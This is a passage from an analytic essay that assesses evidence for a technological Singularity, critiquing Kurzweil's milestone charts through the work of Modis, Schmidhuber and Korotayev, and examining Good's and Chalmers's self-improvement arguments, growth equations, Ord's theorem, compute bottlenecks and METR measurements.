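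The line rises at roughly 45 degrees, so the gap after each event is a fixed fraction of the time between that event and the present. If the fraction is a half, an event 1,000 years ago comes 500 years before the next one, and an event 100 years ago comes 50 years before the next. The rate of events doubles whenever the time until the present halves, and it becomes infinite at the present. This is hyperbolic growth, which Kurzweil rejects when he writes about computing.

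The chart's pace also differs from the one Kurzweil gives elsewhere. In 2001, he wrote that the rate of "paradigm shifts", his term for fundamental changes of method, was doubling every decade. If shifts came every five years in 2000 and the doubling time had always been a decade, they would have come every five million years in 1800. Kurzweil allows for this by adding that the acceleration has itself sped up. But if the milestones follow a 45-degree line, the rate of change becomes infinite at the date when somebody draws the chart.

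### Fifteen lists and one collector

Some critics accused Kurzweil of choosing only events that fit the line. He answered with a second chart, which combines fifteen lists of key events (he said fourteen in 2006). He said the people who made the lists were not trying to prove or disprove his point, and that most of them did not discuss acceleration.

The astronomer Carl Sagan made one of the lists for his "Cosmic Calendar", which compresses the history of the universe into a single year. Five others came from the American Museum of Natural History, the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, a University of Arizona website, a 1991 symposium at the University of California, Los Angeles, and the Nobel prize-winning biochemist Paul Boyer. Four more came from the physicists John Barrow and Joseph Silk (jointly), the astronomer Jean Heidmann, the anthropologist Phillip Tobias and the molecular biologist David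 Nelson. Two came from books on human origins, one edited by Göran Burenhult and one by Donald Johanson and Blake Edgar. The engineer Richard Coren wrote the thirteenth, and the physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis wrote the last two.

Modis had a part in all fifteen lists. He gathered twelve for *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (Modis, 2002) and added one of his own. A referee then told him about Coren's list, which he analysed in an appendix. His second list, from 2003, seems to be mostly a blend of the others. It has 28 entries, the same number as a "canonical" set he had made by merging the earlier lists. It also dates the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs to 54.6 million years ago instead of the accepted 66 million, and such an odd figure looks like an average.

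Modis acknowledged the weaknesses of this material. He supplied the exact dates for the lists by Sagan, Boyer and the museum. He wrote his own list partly because only Sagan's covered the twentieth century, and the calendar format made Sagan's dates less reliable. Kurzweil's fifteen lists therefore depend largely on Modis's choice of events for the twentieth century, the period that matters most to a forecast.

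Two of the compilers did have a theory. Coren was arguing for a general law of growth, as he did in *Empirical Evidence for a Law of Information Growth* (2001), and Modis was looking for a law that had held since the Big Bang. Kurzweil's "most of them" is still accurate, because the other twelve lists were compiled for other purposes.

### Did the choice of events make the line?

The biologist PZ Myers argued on his blog, Pharyngula, that Kurzweil's choice of events was arbitrary and divided recent history more finely than remote history. The ancestors of cows, he pointed out, were passing similar evolutionary milestones for most of the chart's first few billion years. World of Weird Things' *ray kurzweil's exponential mythology* (2009) made a similar complaint about technology, asking why the chart has personal computers but no spaceflight, and printing but no art. (It does have a point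 for early art.)

Omitted events affect the chart less than these critics suppose. Adding spaceflight, for example, would hardly bend the line. Adding an event halfway through a gap lowers the earlier event's point by less than a third of a power of ten, on a chart that covers more than seven powers of ten.

But the same tolerance makes the line weak evidence. The museum's list dates the appearance of anatomically modern humans to 15,000 years ago, and Burenhult's dates it to 200,000 years ago. Heidmann's list dates the invention of writing to 40,000 years ago, about eight times its actual age. The fifteen lists still seem to agree because errors of this size look small on logarithmic axes.

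The chart's geometry also helps produce the straight line. The gap between an event and the next one on the list can't be longer than the first event's age, because the next event must also have happened before the present. A list with about three events in every tenfold stretch of time, such as 100 to 1,000 years ago and 1,000 to 10,000 years ago, will always give a rough 45-degree line. Events spaced evenly, one every hundred million years, would instead form a horizontal row. The 45-degree line therefore appears either because events really have come faster or because the people who make the lists pay more attention to recent times.

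Lists that stay on one subject for a long time help separate these explanations. The *Britannica* list names nine events from the arrival of plants on land, 420 million years ago, to the extinction of the dinosaurs. The gaps between them are 50, 10, 20, 60, 50, 30, 60 and 74 million years. The gaps start to shrink only when the list reaches the ice age and modern humans. Modis noticed the same pattern across his lists, writing that important events in the history of life arrived at a fairly constant rate for almost 800 million years.

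Much of the chart's acceleration therefore comes from changes in what it tracks. The early points concern all life, and the later ones concern our branch of the primates, then human culture, then machines. Coren's list moves from the class of mammals to the superfamily of apes, then to a family, a genus and a species. Each group lies inside the one before, so it has to be younger, and a cow's evolutionary lineage would give a similar series.

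Kurzweil could answer that a history of technology should follow the only one of these lineages that built computers. That is reasonable for a history, but it does not support a law about evolution in general, because most lineages show no such acceleration towards technology.

The lists divide time very coarsely at the far end of the chart. Modis's own list puts the Big Bang, quarks, protons, neutrons and atoms into a single entry, although physicists separate these stages, some of which fall within the first second. Counting years back from the present gives all of them practically the same age, which hides an early slowdown. Korotayev (2024), in *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History*, finds that development in the universe slowed down for a few billion years after the Big Bang, while on Earth it accelerated.

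### Why the chart always points to the present

In 2005 the blogger Kevin Drum noticed that Kurzweil's chart stopped about thirty years before its publication. He extended the line to the month before he wrote and found that major inventions should by then be arriving about a week apart. Kurzweil replied that extending the line is invalid because a logarithmic scale of years before the present cannot show the future. He said the chart's purpose was "simply to show that a phenomenon has in fact accelerated in the past". For forecasting he preferred charts with an ordinary time axis, such as one showing how quickly people adopted the telephone, television and mobile phone. The reply is correct, but it means that the chart, which is titled "Countdown to Singularity", does not predict when the Singularity will happen.

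Kevin Kelly took Drum's point further in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, published on The Technium. If Benjamin Franklin (who died in 1790) had drawn the chart in 1800, Kelly wrote, it would have shown a singularity in 1800. A chart drawn when people built the first cities or invented radio would also have shown a singularity at that time.

Suppose a historian in 2000 lists events from 1,000,000, 500,000 and 250,000 years ago, and keeps halving. The gap between each event and the next is half the event's age. If the historian plots these gaps against the events' ages on logarithmic axes, the points form a straight line, because each halving moves the point the same distance along both axes. After twenty halvings the list is within a year of 2000, and continuing to halve would add infinitely many events within that year.

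Suppose a historian in 1900 had followed the same rule, counting back from that year. The two charts would look identical, except that hers would converge on 1900. Her list would include events in about 1869, 1885, 1892 and 1896. The later list has only one event in the same three decades, in 1878, solely because it counts back from a later date.

Real events show much the same pattern. The table gives the ages of some events from Modis's 2002 list, measured first from 2000 and then from 1800.

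| Event | Years to the next event | Gap as a share of age in 2000 | Gap as a share of age in 1800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agriculture | 5,000 | 50% | 51% |
| Writing and the wheel | 2,500 | 50% | 52% |
| Democracy and city states | 500 | 20% | 22% |
| Christianity | 1,325 | 66% | 74% |
| Gunpowder | 175 | 26% | 37% |
| Renaissance and printing | 275 | 55% | 92% |

On logarithmic axes these differences are small, and both versions look like a straight line leading to the present. Someone in 1800 could have drawn the chart even from a modern author's list.

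But Kelly goes too far when he calls the singularity a phantom that appears whenever anyone looks back on exponential growth. If events really did happen on the dates in the 2000 list, someone in 1900 who knew those dates could have calculated when the trend would end. The last three gaps before 1900 are 488, 244 and 122 years, and continued halving gives an end date of 2000, not 1900. People in different centuries can agree on the end date of a real hyperbolic trend because it is fixed, whereas an effect of perspective moves with the observer. Because Kurzweil plots years before the present, he assumes the end date instead of estimating it.

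### Memory and shared bias

The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber offered an explanation for the moving date in *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* (2006). He first made his own list, with 2040 as the end point and a human lifetime of 80 years as the unit. Modern humans began to spread from Africa 512 lifetimes before 2040, agriculture began 128 lifetimes before, and writing 64. The intervals keep halving through the Greeks, Chinese printing and the Industrial Revolution to personal computers and the World Wide Web, half a lifetime before the end. The dates fit this pattern to within about ten per cent.

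He then advised readers to distrust the list. He wrote that he was born in 1963 and would like to live to see 2040, so he might be picking patterns that suited him. Perhaps people give equal amounts of memory to ever longer stretches of the past. The period between two and four lifetimes ago would then get about as much space in the history books as the period between four and eight. Each stretch would contain the same number of events, which would produce a 45-degree line whether or not history has accelerated.

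Schmidhuber imagined a historian in 1525 looking back on European printing in about 1444, Columbus's voyage 48 years later, and the Reformation 24 years after that. If the gaps kept halving, they would converge in 1540. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes a real forecast of this kind by the American historian Henry Adams. Adams formulated a "Law of Acceleration" in 1904, starting from the doubling of coal production. He later extended it to human thought and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Adams used production figures as well as his sense of history, so forgetting cannot fully explain his mistake. He also assumed that a trend accelerating in his own lifetime would not stop.

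Kurzweil answers all such criticism by saying that independent lists agree. Averaging the lists may cancel errors that differ between compilers, such as when one dates agriculture too early and another too late. It cannot remove an error that they all share, and as Schmidhuber points out, Kurzweil's historians are all contemporaries. They wrote within a few decades of one another, and most read the same textbooks and were interested in humans. Fifteen lists compiled in different centuries would be a better check.

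The shared bias probably does not explain all of the apparent acceleration. Archaeologists find stone tools that hardly changed in design for hundreds of thousands of years, and nobody thinks their makers also had advanced technology that was later forgotten. World population, which does not depend on anyone's opinion of what was important, also grew at an accelerating rate until about 1970. Human life has changed faster since agriculture than it did before. The memory argument casts doubt on how neatly the milestones fit a line and on the line's end date, but not on this broad acceleration.

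### Modis's peak, and the arrival of AI

Modis, whose lists Kurzweil used, reached nearly the opposite conclusion from them. He wanted to measure how complexity had grown. He defined the importance of a milestone as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next one, and he assumed that all major milestones are about equally important. If *I* is that importance and Δ*T* is the gap, the added complexity is

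Δ*C* = *I*/Δ*T*.

The method treats complexity as the inverse of Kurzweil's gaps between milestones, so a gap half as long counts as twice the complexity. It does not measure the complexity of a cell or a city directly.

Modis merged 302 dates into his 28 canonical milestones, numbered them in order, and fitted two curves to them. On the exponential curve, each gap is about 47 per cent as long as the one before. After the Internet, which he dated to 1995, the next gaps would be 13.4 years, 6.3, 3 and 1.4. Because the gaps keep shrinking by the same factor, even an endless series of them adds up to only about 25 years. The curve is therefore exponential when plotted against milestone number, but in calendar time it is hyperbolic and becomes infinite in about 2020.

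His other curve, the slope of a logistic curve, is bell-shaped. It puts the peak of change around 1990 and predicts gaps of 38, 45 and 69 years between successive milestones, starting from the Internet. He preferred it because it fitted better and because the alternative implied that people then alive would see all the change that could ever happen, which he found absurd.

Both curves were statistically acceptable. They differ only towards the end, where most of the data came from Modis himself. When only one list contained a milestone, he had no spread of dates from which to calculate an error, so he assigned an average one. He also tried his method on Coren's list, which gave a peak around 1860, and called this exceptionally good agreement with 1990. That is true on the timescale of the universe, but an uncertainty of 130 years does not help decide whether a Singularity will come in 2045.

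Eighteen years later, *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change—An Update* (Modis, 2020) checked the forecasts. Modis reported that none of the milestones the exponential curve predicted for 2008, 2015 and 2018 had appeared. The logistic curve predicted the next milestone in about 2033, and he thought it might be a cluster of advances in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering. He took this as confirmation that the idea of a Singularity was unnecessary.

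In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) counts AI as a milestone comparable to the Internet and dates it to 2023, ten years earlier than he had forecast. It came 28 years after the previous milestone, which is closer to the 38 years predicted by the logistic curve than to the 13.4 predicted by the exponential one. The exponential curve also predicted many more milestones in those 28 years than the one that occurred.

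The short gap between the Internet and AI is still a problem for the 2002 logistic curve, whose shortest possible gap, at the peak, was about 38 years. In Modis's revised list, 46 years separate the milestone for nuclear energy, DNA and the transistor from the Internet, and the gap from the Internet to AI is much shorter. By his own measure, change was still accelerating three decades after he thought it had peaked. He refitted the curve, which moved the peak to somewhere between the Internet and AI, and wrote that AI seemed to reinforce his earlier conclusion. A curve whose peak moves forward with the data has much the same problem as Kurzweil's chart, because each puts the present at a special point.

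The new data also come from a narrower group of sources. Modis combined Sagan's list, Boyer's list and one he wrote with a colleague with 25 milestones that he got from ChatGPT and then checked and edited. He wrote to more than a hundred Nobel laureates, and two contributed suggestions. ChatGPT was trained on the writings of people who share this bias, so its list is not an independent check.

He takes the memory argument seriously. In 2012 he described a woman who told him he should have included Facebook, which she thought was as important as the Internet, and he wondered whether people would have heard of either in a thousand years. In 2025 he answered that the greatest milestones are unlikely to be forgotten, and that his fit depends mainly on the six since the Renaissance. This reduces the problem of forgetting, but the sixth milestone, AI, has no value on his scale until the next one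 arrives. That leaves only five points to determine a curve with three adjustable constants.

The revised curve predicts the next milestone for 2050 to 2052. An event as important as the Internet before then would count against the curve, if people could agree on the event's importance. *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (Modis, 2026) is more cautious, calling the method a heuristic indicator and leaving open whether the acceleration will continue, level off or reverse.

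### Hyperbolic fits by Korotayev and Panov

Alexander Panov, a Russian physicist, compiled his own series of turning points, from the origin of life to the information revolution. He plotted the rate of events instead of the time to the next event, which made the shape of the curve much clearer. *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* describes this change as very important.

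In the same paper, the Russian social scientist Andrey Korotayev (2018) fitted hyperbolas to Panov's series and to the one Kurzweil took from Modis. In the basic formula, the rate of events at date *t* is *k*/(*T* − *t*), where *k* is a constant and *T* is the date when the rate becomes infinite. Korotayev estimated *T* from the data rather than assuming that history converges on the present. The fits were almost perfect, with *T* at about 2029 for the Kurzweil–Modis series and 2027 for Panov's.

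This partly answers Kelly, because two authors independently arrived at similar dates. But both compiled their series around 2000 and looked back from there. The close fit is also less impressive than it seems, because many rising curves will fit closely when rates range from one event in billions of years to one in decades. Modis and Korotayev each reported an excellent fit to closely related data, using curves that imply different futures.

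The predicted date for *T*, 2029, is now near enough to test. In this series, each gap is roughly half the time left until *T*. Starting from the Internet in 1995, further milestones of the same rank should have arrived in about 2012, 2020 and 2025, with another around the end of 2026. Filling those places with advances in AI, such as deep learning's breakthrough in image recognition in 2012 and the chatbots that became popular in late 2022, would mean giving several steps in a single technology the same rank as agriculture or writing. Myers complained about this finer division of recent history.

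Korotayev himself sees no reason for technology to accelerate by many orders of magnitude near *T*. He interprets the date as an inflection point after which global development will slow over the long term. World population offers a precedent. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted population growth to a hyperbola that reached infinity on 13 November 2026, but the population on that date was a little over eight billion.

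### Huebner's count of innovations

Jonathan Huebner, a physicist at a US Navy research centre, tried to avoid the problem of choosing a few great events by counting thousands of smaller ones. In *A Possible Declining Trend for Worldwide Innovation* (2005), he took more than 7,000 innovations from a reference history of science and technology and divided the number in each period by the world's population. The rate per person peaked in 1873, and American patents per head peaked around the First World War. He estimated that technology had already reached 85 per cent of its economic limit.

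The paper set off a debate in the journal *Technological Forecasting and Social Change*. *The Cybernetic Revolution and Singularity* singles out this debate among the many disputes about the pace of technology. Kurzweil told *New Scientist* that Huebner's list of events was arbitrary and that arbitrary measures give meaningless results. This criticism is fair, and Myers had much the same complaint about Kurzweil's own chart. John Smart, who studies accelerating change, argued that more and more innovation happens inside machines, where historians do not notice it. A new chip design may contain thousands of improvements but get at most one line in a reference book.

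Another difficulty is that Huebner divides innovations by population. This measures how inventive the average person is, but a Singularity depends on the total pace of change, including the contribution of machines. The world had about 1.4 billion people in 1873 and 6.5 billion in 2005, so the total number of innovations could have more than quadrupled without any rise in the rate per head. His result does fit Nordhaus's concern about economic models, that new ideas become harder to find as more people look for them.

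His data probably have their own bias. Historians need time to decide which recent inventions matter, so a reference book may include too few from the latest decades. A short list of great turning points tends to favour recent decades instead. Patent data don't rely on historians' judgment, but they are affected by changes in law and by how companies use patents.

### Dates from similar data

Analysts have drawn very different dates from lists of historical events.

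| Analysis | Pattern | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Huebner, innovations per head | Peak, then decline | 1873 |
| Modis, logistic fit | Peak, then decline | About 1990 |
| Modis, exponential fit | Infinite rate of change | About 2020 |
| Korotayev, Panov's series | Slowdown begins | About 2027 |
| Korotayev, Kurzweil–Modis series | Slowdown begins | About 2029 |
| Schmidhuber, halving gaps | Gaps shrink to nothing | 2040 |

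The Singularity dates drawn from milestone charts depend on which recent events an author includes and which curve he prefers, and the older events do little to settle either choice. The charts are reasonable evidence that human societies have changed much faster in the last few centuries than in the Stone Age, but they do not establish that biology and technology follow a single law, and they cannot date a Singularity. Even a perfect record of past milestones would not settle what happens when machines begin to invent, because no machine produced any of those milestones.

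## The argument from machines that improve themselves

I. J. Good argued for an intelligence explosion by considering what a single machine could do and what would follow, without relying on historical trends. In the process he described, which researchers now call recursive self-improvement, an AI system improves AI systems, including itself, and the improved systems then do the same.

### Good's argument, step by step

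Written out as premises, Good's reasoning is short:

1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine, which far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than any human can.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, and so on.
5. So machine intelligence will explode and leave human intelligence far behind.

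The move from step 3 to step 4 needs justification, because a machine that designs better than people can't necessarily design a machine better than itself. In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers argued that it can, because people designed the first such machine, and a machine that can outdo the best human design can therefore improve on the design people gave it.

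That reasoning works only once, because no human designed the next machine. From then on, each gain in intelligence has to bring a gain in design ability, and the gains must not shrink too fast. Suppose the first machine builds a successor that is 10 per cent more intelligent, the next improvement is 5 per cent, and each later improvement is half the one before. Every machine designs a better one, but even an endless series of them raises intelligence by only about 21 per cent in total.

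### Chalmers's version

Chalmers rebuilt the argument around three levels of machine. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument then runs:

1. There will be AI before long, unless something prevents it.
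2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after, unless something prevents it.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after, unless something prevents it.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long, unless something prevents it.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. The "something" covers only what stops intelligent systems from using an ability they have, such as a disaster, a lack of interest or a deliberate ban. If it covered anything that might prevent a Singularity, the argument would be almost empty.

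To support the first premise, Chalmers argues that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster. He also argues that the brain is a machine, which engineers could in principle simulate.

The second premise depends on how people create the first AI. Developers can extend machine learning by improving the learning algorithm or training for longer, but copying a brain more faithfully does not make the copy cleverer than the original. Chalmers therefore thinks mind uploading could speed up progress towards AI+ but would not be enough on its own.

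The third premise restates Good's argument and fills its gap with what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He does not need this to hold for ever. If superintelligence means a hundred times human intelligence and each generation improves by 10 per cent, 49 generations are enough.

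### Intelligence as a quantity

These premises require different ways of measuring intelligence. To call a machine AI+, one only has to rank it above the most intelligent human, but the proportionality thesis needs a scale on which "10 per cent more intelligent" means something, and nobody has one. Chalmers concedes that if the argument works on one scale, it will almost certainly fail on another, such as the logarithm of the first.

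Whether the progress of chess programs looks linear or exponential depends on the scale used to measure it. Their Elo ratings have risen at a roughly steady rate, but an Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, based on a player's odds of winning. Toby Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that the programs have improved exponentially on that measure.

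The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard Chalmers present the argument and complained, in an article for the technology-ethics institute IEET, that Chalmers refused to define AI, AI+ or AI++. The published paper does define them, but its comparison with a mouse includes no unit of measurement.

Chalmers has a better answer, which replaces general intelligence with two abilities. The first, such as programming ability, must amplify itself, so that systems with more of it can build systems with still more. The second is an ability people care about, such as scientific reasoning, and it must rise when programming ability rises. This version can be tested, because programming ability is easier to measure than intelligence. It also adds a way for the argument to fail, since programming ability might grow explosively while many other abilities lag.

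### The equation for feedback

Sandberg's equation for the growth of knowledge can also describe AI that improves AI. Let *A* stand for the capability of AI systems:

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^*p*, with *A* = 1 at the start.

The exponent *p* plays the part of his φ, the strength of the feedback, so doubling *A* multiplies the pace of progress by 2^*p*. If *p* is ½, dividing both sides by √*A* and integrating gives

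2(√*A* − 1) = *t*, so *A* = (1 + *t*/2)².

Progress gets faster in absolute terms, but each doubling takes longer than the one before: 0.83 units of time, then 1.17, then 1.66. If *p* is 1, the solution is the exponential *A* = e^*t*, and every doubling takes 0.69. If *p* is 2, dividing by *A*² and integrating gives

1 − 1/*A* = *t*, so *A* = 1/(1 − *t*).

This is hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity when *t* is 1.

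| Time | *p* = ½ | *p* = 1 | *p* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 2.2 | 2.7 | 100 |
| 1 | 2.25 | 2.7 | infinite |
| 10 | 36 | 22,026 | – |

Halfway to the explosion, the three curves are still close together.

Recent work on AI takes the value of *p* from an economic model of research by Charles Jones. Leaving out constants, it is

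d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1−β) *E*^λ,

where *E* is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ measures how much extra progress comes from extra researchers, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Human researchers multiply slowly, so β acts as a drag. If AI does all the research, however, *E* grows in proportion to *A*, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many artificial researchers. The combined exponent is then *p* = 1 + λ − β. Growth is hyperbolic if λ exceeds β or, in the usual notation, if the ratio *r* = λ/β is above 1.

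Ord notes that this describes an explosion of efficiency, in which the number of artificial researchers keeps growing but their ability stays the same. It could understate the effect of AI, because AI might also become more intelligent.

In September 2026 Alan Chan and a large group of co-authors, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, published estimates of these numbers. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives the central estimates as λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so *r* is about 1.39. Each doubling of capability then takes about 76 per cent as long as the last. If capability now doubles in 4.5 months, nine doublings will take some 17 months and infinitely many will take 19. Chan's group, like Sandberg, interprets the infinity as the point where the model breaks down.

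The inputs are uncertain. A λ above 1 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles progress, whereas economists usually assume that researchers partly duplicate one another's work. One estimate of *r* also has a 90 per cent interval from 0.73 to 2.09. At the bottom of that range, with the same β, each doubling takes about a fifth longer than the one before as the feedback fades.

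### Solomonoff's sum and Ord's theorem

In 1985, the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff estimated when the explosion would come, based on increases in chip speed. Suppose human engineers double the speed of computers every two years, and then AI systems of the same ability take over. Their first doubling also takes two years, but they then run twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the one after that half a year, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would take 2 + 1 + ½ + … = 4 years.

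Hans Moravec later showed that the total time can be finite even if speeds don't double with each generation. If speed rose in proportion to the generation number, the waiting times would be 2, 1, ⅔, ½ years and so on, which add up to infinity. But if speed rose with the square of the generation number, the times would be 2, ½, ²⁄₉, ⅛ years and so on, which add up to about 3.3 years.

Ord gives the general rule that if capability *A* grows smoothly at an always positive rate *f*(*A*), it reaches infinity at a finite date exactly when the integral of 1/*f*(*A*), from the starting level to infinity, is finite. 1/*f*(*A*) is the time needed to gain one more unit, so the integral adds up all the waiting times. Starting from 1, the integral is 1 for *f*(*A*) = *A*². For *f*(*A*) = *A* it is infinite, so exponential growth never reaches infinity in finite time.

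AI development does not proceed smoothly, though. Somebody has to design, train and test a system before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the time for one trip around this loop the generation time. Let *T*ₙ be the generation time of the *n*th trip, and Δ*A*ₙ the capability it adds. His theorem says that *A* reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if

Σ*T*ₙ is finite and Σ*ΔA*ₙ is infinite.

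Capability can grow without limit in a finite time only if infinitely many generations of machines fit into that time, because a finite number of generations, each adding a finite amount, gives a finite total. If generation times shrink too slowly for that, finite gains, however large, cannot make up for it. The gains must also add up without limit, or capability would stop at a ceiling.

This changes what the equation implies when *p* = 2. If each generation adds *A*² to the capability *A* and takes six months, *A* goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442 in two and a half years. This growth is double exponential, but *A* never becomes infinite, whereas in the smooth version of the equation it does so after six months.

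Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to shrink towards zero. An AI system might rewrite the tools around it in seconds, but training a better model takes months, and replacing the machines that print chips takes decades. He considers it plausible that growth would accelerate while AI took over the work, settle into a faster exponential once generation times could not get any shorter, and finally level off. Li and colleagues reach a similar result with a fixed delay between making a discovery and using it. In their model, any delay prevents capability from becoming infinite in a finite time. With a delay of three months and *r* at 1.39, the logarithm of capability eventually doubles about every six months, so a thousandfold gain would become a millionfold gain half a year later.

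Progress could therefore become too fast for people to understand even without a mathematical singularity. Ord points out that running research ten times faster would produce a decade of progress every year, even if the shape of the curve stayed the same.

The theorem is less favorable to a merger. Chalmers allows that enhanced brains could start an intelligence explosion by finding further ways to enhance themselves, but he expects their slow biological core to make this a first stage at best. Each generation of enhancement takes a long time because surgeons have to fit the improved devices and people have to learn to use them. Unless the machines did most of the thinking, merged minds would fall behind software that improves itself without human brains.

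### The complexity brake

In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves argued that intelligence gets harder to understand as research advances, because scientists need more specialized knowledge and more complicated theories the deeper they look into a natural system. They called this the complexity brake. Allen and Greaves thought that software as intelligent as a person would first require a detailed science of cognition, which faster computers could not supply. They added that evolution has shaped each of the brain's circuits for its own job, so understanding one would not explain the others.

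Kurzweil replied the same year in *Don't Underestimate the Singularity* that the brain's design has to fit into the genome. By his estimate, the genome compresses to about 50 million bytes, roughly half of them for the brain. That is far too little to specify trillions of connections individually, so the brain must repeat a limited number of patterns.

He is right that the genome cannot describe every circuit separately. But a short description can be very hard to understand, and the genome produces an intelligent adult only with the help of a body and years of learning.

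Both sides assumed that engineers would have to understand intelligence in order to build it. Developers built today's AI systems by training them on huge amounts of data, and still know little about how the systems work. The brake has therefore slowed AI much less than Allen and Greaves expected. A similar brake could still appear if each improvement in training methods takes more work to find than the last.

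### Whether ideas run out too fast

Economists have measured that difficulty in other fields. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) compares the progress of several industries with the research effort behind it. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) emphasizes the result for computer chips. Research productivity in that industry fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, and Moore's law continued only because companies kept adding researchers and money. Drug research has also become less productive. A billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, yielded more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s.

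Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked. The easiest discoveries are made first, which leaves harder ones for later researchers, however skilled they are. Artificial researchers would face the same difficulty as human ones, and even a mild decline in the returns to research would add up over many rounds of self-improvement.

The chip figures support his conclusion less well than they seem to. Transistor counts doubled about 21 times in those 43 years, while research effort rose eighteen-fold, or a little over four doublings. Each doubling of effort thus sustained about five doublings of the transistor count, which makes *r* about 5. If AI systems had been doing the research, and their number had doubled whenever transistor counts did, there would have been far more researchers than the work required. Research productivity can therefore fall steeply and still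 leave enough feedback for an explosion. This calculation leaves out the cost of chip factories, and the ratio for AI software may be much lower.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) develops this reply into an economic model in which automated research in one sector helps research in others, and higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI, automating all software research and 5 per cent of research elsewhere produced a singularity within six years. The result depends on this feedback outweighing diminishing returns, which Thorstad doubts.

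He also argues that capability rises much more slowly than the resources used to produce it. Studies of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil exploration found exponential growth in computing power but at best linear growth in performance. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. Ord's point about Elo ratings is a good answer for chess and Go, because the linear trend there comes from a logarithmic scale. It does not answer the weather forecasting example, which Quiggin also used, because an extra day of accurate forecast is a natural unit.

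Thorstad is most convincing on Chalmers's evidence for the proportionality thesis. Chalmers wrote that the fairly small difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person seemed to determine whether someone could design a computer or nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this is one case, from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer.

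Ord's mathematics supports Thorstad, because whether growth explodes depends on the whole future curve, not one stretch of it. But the same result also weakens the case against an explosion, since a period of diminishing returns cannot rule out stronger returns later.

### Computing power as a bottleneck

Artificial researchers could multiply quickly, but they would still need computers to run their experiments. Thorstad points out that if a process has ten equally long parts and nine of them become instantaneous, the whole process is only ten times faster.

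In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily research labour can replace computing power. Economists call this measure the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, enough extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips, but if it is below 1, adding researchers soon stops helping.

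Their basic model put the elasticity above 1, which would permit an explosion. A second model accounted for the growing size of the most advanced systems and the resulting rise in the cost of experiments at that scale. It put the elasticity close to zero, which would stop an explosion driven by software alone. The disagreement comes down to whether researchers can learn what they need from small, cheap experiments or have to test ideas on systems as large as the latest ones.

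In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson accept that such bottlenecks will slow progress but describe a way around them. Better algorithms have repeatedly made experiments and training runs more efficient, so the same chips could complete more of them, and sooner. This would also shorten the generation time, though not indefinitely, and Eth and Davidson do not suggest otherwise.

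### How much of the research AI now does

AI systems already help to build their successors. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* describes some observers who think this looks like the start of Good's loop. Others compare it to the move from machine code to modern programming languages. The difference is partly one of degree, so measurements matter.

The best-known series comes from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. It gives models tasks, mostly in software, that skilled people have also been timed doing. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that it has a 50% chance of completing. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a forum post from early 2026, calculated that horizons were growing tenfold a year, or doubling about every 3.6 months, compared with about threefold a year before 2024. The post predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027.

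Such rapid improvement also makes progress harder to measure with this test. Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report*. Ord notes that in August 2026 the longest task still took only 16 hours, so METR could not use the tasks to measure longer horizons.

However, a time horizon is an awkward measure for an intelligence explosion. Ord compares it to the average time a machine runs between failures. If a system makes one mistake in 100 steps, then one in 1,000, and finally none, that average goes to infinity even though the system has only become more reliable. A model with an infinite time horizon would perform perfectly on the kinds of task METR sets, but it might still learn slowly or lack original ideas.

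Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found a speed-up on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in both fields, so companies can train models by rewarding correct ones. Chalmers's argument from two abilities left open whether rapid progress in a self-amplifying ability would extend to other abilities. Programming, his example of a self-amplifying ability, is improving quickly, but progress elsewhere may not have sped up in the same way.

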